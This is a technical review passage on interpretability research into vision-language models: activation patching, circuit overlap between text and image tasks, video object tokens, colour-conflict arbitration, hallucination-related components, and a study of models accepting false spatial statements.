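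Repair before the limit doesn't require restoring every image token. Bhutani and colleagues used attribution patching to rank the 576 tokens that LLaVA's projector outputs. Restoring about 11 of the top-ranked tokens had half the effect of restoring all of them, while matching that with randomly chosen tokens took about 127. The top-ranked tokens overlapped only slightly with the high-norm tokens in which the encoder stores summaries, so those summaries don't explain the result.

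### The same task in text and in pictures

In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared the parts a VLM uses to solve the same problem when it is given as text and as an image. One task was to count the bananas in a list of words or in a picture. The other four were arithmetic, the order of coloured objects, facts about people and landmarks, and sentiment. They tested Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B.

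For each version of a task, the team scored every attention head and MLP neuron at every position with a form of attribution patching. They kept the highest-scoring components and replaced the rest with activations from a prompt with a different answer. They defined the circuit as the smallest set that preserved more than 80% of the effect on the answer. Text circuits contained 7% of the components on average and image circuits 15%, partly because images have more positions.

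Overall, the text and image circuits shared about 18% of their components, after a correction for overlap by chance. The amount depended on the position:

| Positions | Average overlap | Does the circuit still work after a swap? |
|---|---|---|
| The image or the text that replaces it | Close to zero | No better than with random components |
| The question | 12% | Mostly yes |
| The last position | 38% | Mostly yes |

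In one swap, for example, the model processed the picture while the team kept the question-word components that had been selected for text. Performance stayed high after swapping, which suggests that different components can perform the same function. This also makes the low overlap harder to interpret. If several sets of components work well enough, two circuits can look separate because the selection happened to pick different sets, even if the model doesn't need different ones.

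The image and text versions of a task differ mainly in how the model processes the positions that hold the image or the matching text. Nikankin and colleagues found that visual tokens became more similar to the matching text tokens in later layers, after most of their information had moved to later positions. They compared vectors from the same layer, so this is compatible with *LatentLens*, which found that early visual tokens resemble text from the middle layers. Nikankin and colleagues therefore saved the visual tokens from a later layer and inserted them at an earlier layer in a second run. This back-patching may help because it makes the more text-like vectors available early enough for later positions to use them.

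Back-patching raised accuracy on the image tasks by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about 32% of the gap with text. Pixtral's gain of 17.8 points on sentiment accounts for roughly a quarter of the total, while Qwen2-VL gained only 0.3 points on factual recall. The team chose the best pair of layers from many. As a control, they applied similar back-patching to text prompts, and the gains were smaller in about 79% of cases, so extra computation alone seems unlikely to explain the improvement.

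### Video

In a video, the evidence for an answer may be spread across several frames. *CIRCUITPROBE* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adapted Neo and colleagues' experiments to questions about actions and their order, using VLMs from the LLaVA-NeXT, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL families. A model that divides each of $T$ frames into $P$ patches passes $T\times P$ visual tokens to its language model, so an object can occupy hundreds of tokens.

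The team replaced an object's tokens across the frames with an average visual token. In the video-trained LLaVA-NeXT, replacing 354 object tokens reduced accuracy on open questions to 17.3% of its original level, while replacing 900 random tokens reduced it only to 89.3%. The video-trained LLaVA-OneVision kept 60.8% of its accuracy without the object's tokens, so the information seems less concentrated in them or easier to guess. For both models, the team had kept only questions that the model got wrong when they masked the object, which makes a large drop more likely.

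Zhang and colleagues next replaced the object's visual tokens with the embedding of its name, such as "towel". Accuracy rose from 17.3% to 82.9%, while a wrong name made performance worse. They infer that the model reasons with concepts aligned to language. But the answer to an open question of the form "Which object...?" is the object's name, so the edit may simply have put the answer in the prompt for the model to copy.

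Removing a towel from the frames also tests whether the model relies on the towel, not whether it represents that someone picked it up before opening the door. To test for order, Zhang and colleagues altered the frames and tracked the effects with the logit lens. Object and action words became readable in the middle to late layers, and the model seemed to add up the contents of separate frames more than track their order.

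Finally, they used attention patterns to select heads that seemed to specialise in time and strengthened them in those layers. Accuracy on TempCompass, a benchmark of questions about time in videos, rose by up to 2.4 percentage points, so the selected heads can affect such answers. The selection may have missed other heads that carry temporal information, because Kim and colleagues found that attention is a poor guide to a head's importance, at least for naming objects in still images.

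## When a concept can be read from the image tokens, does the model use it?

Neo and colleagues applied the logit lens to LLaVA's image tokens for a photograph of apples and found that some background tokens decoded to number words. Ablating those tokens left LLaVA's description unchanged. From the logit lens alone, one could easily conclude that LLaVA counts the apples and stores the total in those tokens to use in its description.

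Information can be decodable from an image token without the model using it. It is decodable if a researcher can recover it from the token's vector, and the model uses it if changing it would change the answer. Suppose the vector at a background patch is (3, 1), the lens reads the first coordinate as a count, and every later attention head reads only the second. The lens correctly outputs "three", but replacing the 3 with a 0 has no effect on the answer. Replacing the 1 might have a large effect, even if no lens can decode it as a word.

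An ablation can also mislead. If LLaVA also stores the count in the tokens for the apples, it can lose the background copy without harm. The result shows only that LLaVA didn't need the background tokens for this description, not that it ignores the count. *LatentLens* made far more tokens readable but included no causal test, so its matches don't show whether the model uses those concepts.

### Wrong answers with the evidence present

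Veikherman and colleagues measured how often a VLM answers wrongly even though its visual tokens contain the evidence for the right answer. They used 6,074 photographs and questions such as "What is the color of the traffic light?", followed by a list of 11 colours, 15 materials or 5 shapes. They counted a wrong answer as a failure to use evidence if their rank-based classifier detected the correct attribute and another classifier detected the object. By this count, such failures made up 84.4% of the errors of LLaVA-1.6-7B and 70.0% of those of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

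Because the classifiers make mistakes, the team also derived bounds. Let $\mu$ be the true share of errors in which the evidence is present, and call it a miss when the classifiers don't find it. Among the errors,

$$P(\text{miss})=\mu\,P(\text{miss}\mid\text{present})+(1-\mu)\,P(\text{miss}\mid\text{absent})$$

Dropping the first term, which can't be negative, and rearranging gives

$$\mu\ \ge\ 1-\frac{P(\text{miss})}{P(\text{miss}\mid\text{absent})}$$

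Nobody can measure the last probability directly, because nobody knows which errors lack the evidence. Veikherman and colleagues instead use the miss rate after adding moderate noise to the object, and assume that the true rate is at least as high. This gives lower bounds of 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. LLaVA's miss rate on the original photographs is 15.6%, so its bound implies a miss rate of about 69% with noise.

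The assumption is cautious in one respect, because a person can still recognise the object at this noise level, so some evidence probably survives in the tokens. But the classifiers were trained on clean photographs and may miss a noisy object simply because its tokens are unfamiliar. In a clean photograph of a lawn, they might also predict "green" from the surroundings when the encoder has lost the colour. If the true miss rate were only 25%, the lower bound for LLaVA would fall to 38%.

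Some errors may come from the labels. To shorten the lists, the team merged fine-grained descriptions into broader ones, and "octagonal" became "triangular". A VLM that calls an octagonal sign "round" is marked wrong, while a classifier trained on the merged labels can learn that octagons count as triangular. The method would count this error as unused evidence, although the VLM only lacked the labelling rule. Most of the merged labels are more sensible than this one, so this problem probably affects few errors.

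The diagnosis also doesn't identify what went wrong, because the classifiers are given the object's location, while the VLM has to find the object. To test whether directing the VLM to the object helps, the team increased the attention from the text to the object's tokens in every head and layer. They added 2 to the attention scores for those tokens before the softmax, so that an attention weight of 0.1, for example, became 0.45. This corrected 25.2% of the errors with detected evidence and 12% of those without, but made 4.74% of the previously correct answers wrong.

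The difference between 25.2% and 12% is the best evidence that the classifiers detect something the VLM could have used. Still, three quarters of the cases with supposedly usable visual evidence didn't end in a correct answer. In some of these cases, the evidence may be in a form that the later attention heads can't use. For instance, colour becomes much easier to read from Qwen's visual tokens near the last layer, well after the point where Bhutani and colleagues found that restoring the image tokens no longer repairs most answers.

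### A blue banana

A stricter test uses images that contradict what the model has learned about the world. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* shows VLMs 493 pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue banana, and asks for the object's colour. If a model answers "yellow", either it didn't encode the blue or it did but answered from prior knowledge.

The team compared each model's internal states for the blue banana with its states for a normal one. In all ten models, the average distance between the two was similar whether the model favoured "blue" or "yellow", with the ratio of the two averages ranging from 0.81 to 1.20. Linear classifiers could detect the altered attribute a tenth of the way through the network, about equally well in both cases. The team concluded that the models encode the colour but then fail to act on it.

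This is plausible, but the measurements are coarse. The distance reflects any difference between the two pictures, not just the colour. In its limitations, the team calls for classifiers trained on specific attribute labels, so the existing ones may have relied on other features that accompany the recolouring. The team also reports that the gap between the "blue" and "yellow" logits in the last layer predicts success, with a rank correlation of 0.847 across seven models. This is close to circular, because the team defined success as "blue" having the higher logit there.

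For a causal test, they patched nine of the models on 100 pictures each. They saved the states from the run on the normal banana and copied them into the run on the blue one, near the layer where the lead usually passes from "yellow" to "blue". Patching the whole sequence must change the answer, as the discussion of corrupted images explained, but patching only part of it is informative. The table shows how many of the 100 answers changed from the colour in the picture to the usual colour:

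| Model | All positions patched | Image positions only | Text positions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78 | 77 | 1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 60 | 58 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-Janus-Pro | 82 | 83 | 0 |
| InternVL2-8B | 63 | 51 | 1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 82 | 57 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 84 | 84 | 0 |

In the LLaVA models, patching the image positions produced 97% to 100% of the full effect, and patching the text positions changed at most 2% of answers in any model. So at that depth the answer still depended almost entirely on the image tokens. This is good evidence that the models use the colour stored there.

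In the smaller Qwen2-VL, patching the image positions alone gave only 70% of the full effect. About 25 answers changed only when the team patched the image and text positions together. The text positions probably already held some of the colour information by then, so "blue" from either source was enough to block "yellow". Qwen2-VL's patch came relatively late in the network, which may explain some of the difference from LLaVA-1.5. It can't explain all of it, because LLaVA-OneVision switches from "yellow" to "blue" at 60% of its depth and still kept 99% of the effect.

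All these patches change a correct "blue" to "yellow". They show that the models use the image tokens when they answer correctly, but give little evidence about why the models answer incorrectly in other cases. A patch that changed an incorrect "yellow" to "blue" would be more relevant to those errors.

A steering experiment comes closest to such a repair. The team averaged the difference between the states for recoloured and normal pictures, then added this average to every position of 293 new cases. At each model's best layer, accuracy rose from 86.0% to 87.4% in LLaVA-1.5, from 83.6% to 87.0% in InternVL2 and from 88.4% to 91.8% in Qwen2-VL. A more elaborate version gained at most 3.8 percentage points.

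The gains are hard to explain if the model has good information and only fails to act on it. In InternVL2, steering worked best in layer 3 and did almost nothing in the layer where "blue" usually becomes the leading answer. The visual signal may have been too weak in the cases that early steering corrected. Steering could also help by pushing the model away from usual colours, since the test is made up of unusual ones.

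Some of the "yellow" cases counted as failures in the comparison of internal states may not have been wrong answers. InternVL2's final logits favour the colour in the picture in 58% of cases, but the model scored 83.6% before steering, and a random subset of pictures is unlikely to account for such a gap.

### One picture, two questions

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* uses the same pictures to study the opposite problem. A VLM is shown a blue strawberry and asked either what colour it is in the picture or what colour a strawberry usually is. The five VLMs answered the first question well, but their accuracy on the second fell from over 91% with normal pictures to between 17.7% and 55.7% with recoloured ones, because they kept naming the colour in the picture.

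The team kept only the pictures on which a model answered both questions correctly, which left between 73 and 212 of 467, depending on the model. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time, at the last position, from the run with one question into the run with the other. If copying a head's output moves the answer towards "red" in one direction and towards "blue" in the other, that head helps decide between them. Only 8 to 24 heads per model stood out in this way.

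This kind of patch tests whether a head is sufficient to change the answer. The team set the outputs of the whole group to zero to test whether the heads are necessary. This changed most answers about the usual colour and very few about the colour in the picture. They concluded that VLMs follow the image by default and need a small set of heads to override the image.

The prompt is the only difference between the runs, however, so the procedure may favour heads that respond to the word "usually". As a check, the team kept the prompt and swapped the picture, selected heads again, and removed those. The table shows the share of answers that changed:

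| Model | Heads from the prompt swap: "usually" answers | Same heads: "here" answers | Heads from the picture swap: "usually" answers | Same heads: "here" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 84.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.4% | 2.4% | 0.5% | 9.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 75.0% | 7.5% | 3.8% | 32.1% |
| PaliGemma-3B | 95.9% | 0.8% | 35.7% | 17.4% |
| PaliGemma-10B | 88.7% | 1.7% | 25.7% | 1.8% |

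The team reads this as support for the original asymmetry, since removing heads never changed more than 40.6% of the answers about the picture. That limit does suggest that the colour in the picture has more routes to the answer. But in three of the five models, the second set of heads matters more for answers about the picture than for answers from prior knowledge, the reverse of the main result. So in at least some models, answers about the picture also depend on particular heads, and the prompt swap mostly fails to find them.

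A head may never output zero in normal use, so setting its output to zero could damage the model generally. The "here" answers serve as a control, because general damage should have changed them as well.

A head can be sufficient without being necessary if other heads carry the same information, which seems to happen when VLMs name objects. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 85.5% of the changes caused by removing the group of heads could not be reproduced by removing any single head, and removing the most important head alone changed 9.4% of answers. In PaliGemma-3B, removing one head in layer 15 changed 58.7%. A researcher who removed heads only one at a time would conclude that these heads matter greatly in PaliGemma and hardly at all in Qwen.

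The heads also work differently across models. In the Qwen models and LLaVA-NeXT, they shift about a fifth of their attention away from the image when the question asks about the usual colour. In PaliGemma, their attention to the image hardly changes, but they collect different vectors. Attention maps would therefore reveal the switch in only some of these models.

The result extends beyond colour. Repeating the selection on a small set of other odd pictures, such as a snowplough clearing sand, found most of the same heads. Removing the heads selected on this set changed 38.1% to 59.3% of the answers based on prior knowledge and 3.7% to 14.3% of those based on the picture. Each model had only 17 to 33 usable examples, and the difference wasn't significant in LLaVA-NeXT.

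### Why the two designs disagree about the last position

The two studies seem to contradict each other about patching the last position. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* swaps the picture and finds that this patch changes at most 1% of answers from the colour in the picture to the usual colour. It concludes that this standard method fails for VLMs. But *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* swaps the prompt and patches only the last position. In LLaVA-NeXT, copying that position's full state from the "here" run into the "usually" run changes half of the answers as early as layer 12 of 32. At a similar depth, the picture-swap patch almost never turned "blue" into "yellow".

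At layer 12, the last position probably encodes the question but not yet the colour. Patching in a different question is enough when both runs share a picture, because later heads can still read "blue" from the image tokens. If the runs share a question but have different pictures, the patch changes nothing important, and later heads read the same colour as before. Patching the last position can therefore work in VLMs, but it fails at layers before the relevant information has reached that position.

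This also limits what we can learn from the prompt swap about when visual information appears. A patch at layer 12 that makes the model's output match the picture may have copied an instruction to use the picture without copying the colour.

Neither design isolates the conflict between image and knowledge. The prompt-swap team suggests crossing both factors, with two prompts and two pictures. If $E$ is a component's effect in each condition, the quantity of interest is

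$$\big(E_{\text{usually, blue}}-E_{\text{usually, red}}\big)-\big(E_{\text{here, blue}}-E_{\text{here, red}}\big)$$

This value is zero for a head that responds only to the prompt or only to the picture. It would be nonzero for a head that matters specifically when a picture of a blue strawberry is paired with a question about strawberries in general.

### Components that promote absent objects

Object hallucination raises the same question, because a model that reports an absent dog might be ignoring the image or misreading it. Liu and colleagues patched five VLMs on 1,000 yes/no questions from POPE, chosen so that the absent objects were ones that often appear alongside the objects in the picture. They corrupted the visual tokens with noise, restored one attention or MLP block at a time, and scored each block by the logit difference.

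They then assigned blocks to a "grounding pathway" if restoring them helped more on correct answers, or to a "hallucination pathway" if restoring them had a larger effect during hallucinations. After correcting for multiple tests and requiring a minimum effect size, they found between 26 and 48 such blocks in each model.

In every model, the grounding blocks pushed towards the right answer on correct samples and towards the wrong one on hallucinations. Liu and colleagues call this a polarity flip and suggest that the model's non-visual expectations control these blocks when it hallucinates. But the experiment would also produce a flip if the blocks did the same job throughout, passing on a correct reading of the image in one case and a misreading in the other. Suppose the correct answer is "no", the noisy run is tied, and a block carries half of the clean run's lead, whichever answer is ahead.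 If "no" leads by 2 in the clean run, restoring the block gives +1. If "yes" leads by 2, restoring it gives −1.

The intervention is more informative. The team multiplied the outputs of the hallucination blocks by 0.25 or 0.5, choosing the factor on 100 questions and testing it on 400 others. They compared this with scaling random blocks and with a steering method that adds a learned direction to selected attention heads. The table gives the change in wrong "yes" answers, in percentage points:

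| Model | Hallucination rate before | Hallucination blocks scaled | Random blocks scaled | Learned direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 7.5% | −4.4 | +1.1 | −1.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 5.5% | −2.0 | – | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 16.5% | −14.0 | +7.2 | −7.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 14.5% | −10.0 | +0.7 | −11.0 |
| InternVL3-14B | 15.5% | −6.5 | – | −0.5 |

The random control shows that the choice of blocks matters. The relative reductions ranged from 40% to 76%. LLaVA's 40% is only about four questions, though, and the team had to restrict the intervention to its ten strongest blocks to protect accuracy. Liu and colleagues say that scaling consistently beats the learned direction, but scaling did slightly worse in InternVL3-8B.

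Fewer wrong "yes" answers don't necessarily mean better use of the image, because a model can avoid them all by always answering "no". Four of the models did this when the team set their grounding blocks to zero, and their accuracy fell to chance. Scaling the hallucination blocks lowered accuracy by at most 2 points, but a model whose accuracy barely changes may still be missing more of the objects that are present. Half of the questions concern such objects, so if Llama's rate of wrong "yes" answers falls by 14 points, its accuracy should rise by 7 points, provided it recognises present objects as well as before. If its accuracy stayed level instead, its rate of wrong "no" answers must have risen by 14 points. Reporting the two error rates separately would show how much of the gain comes from a general shift towards "no".

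The blocks also don't explain every kind of hallucination. With the same settings on another benchmark, errors about relations between objects fell by 36% to 47% in three models, but errors about attributes fell noticeably in only two. The components that lead a model to report an absent dog may therefore have little to do with its mistake about the blue banana.

### Agreeing with false statements

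A VLM can also accept a false claim made by the user. *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models*, a 2025 study by a single researcher, tested models on visibly false statements such as "The couch is above the teddy bear". LLaVA-1.5-7B marked 78% of them as true, and Qwen-VL-chat marked 75%. Swapping "left" for "right" in a statement almost never changed either model's answer, though it always should have.

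CLIP accepted only 12% of the false statements, but the comparison is unfair to the VLMs because CLIP had to choose the better match from candidate texts, while the VLMs judged each statement separately and could accept them all. On the swaps, CLIP scored 57.1%, with a confidence interval from 44.1% to 69.4%, so it may not distinguish "left" from "right" much better than chance.

The patching experiment paired two false statements about the same image, one that LLaVA had rejected (the clean run) and one that it had accepted (the corrupted run). Copying activations from the clean run into the corrupted run corrected the answer in about 23% of cases. Patching attention layers corrected more answers than patching MLPs, and a few heads accounted for most of the corrections. The study reports that the effects survived two controls, copying a run's own activations back into it and copying activations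 from unrelated examples.

The study's account of where the repairs occur is less convincing. It attributes them to "mid-to-late cross-attention layers", but LLaVA-1.5 has no cross-attention, since its visual tokens sit in the same sequence as the text. It also singles out layers 7 and 8, which are early in a 32-layer language model.

A successful repair also doesn't show that the image tokens already contained the evidence. The clean run ends in "FALSE", so the patch may have copied a tendency to reject statements regardless of the picture. Applying the same patch to true statements would help settle this. If LLaVA rejected those too, the patched heads would control how readily it agrees rather than whether it uses what the image shows.
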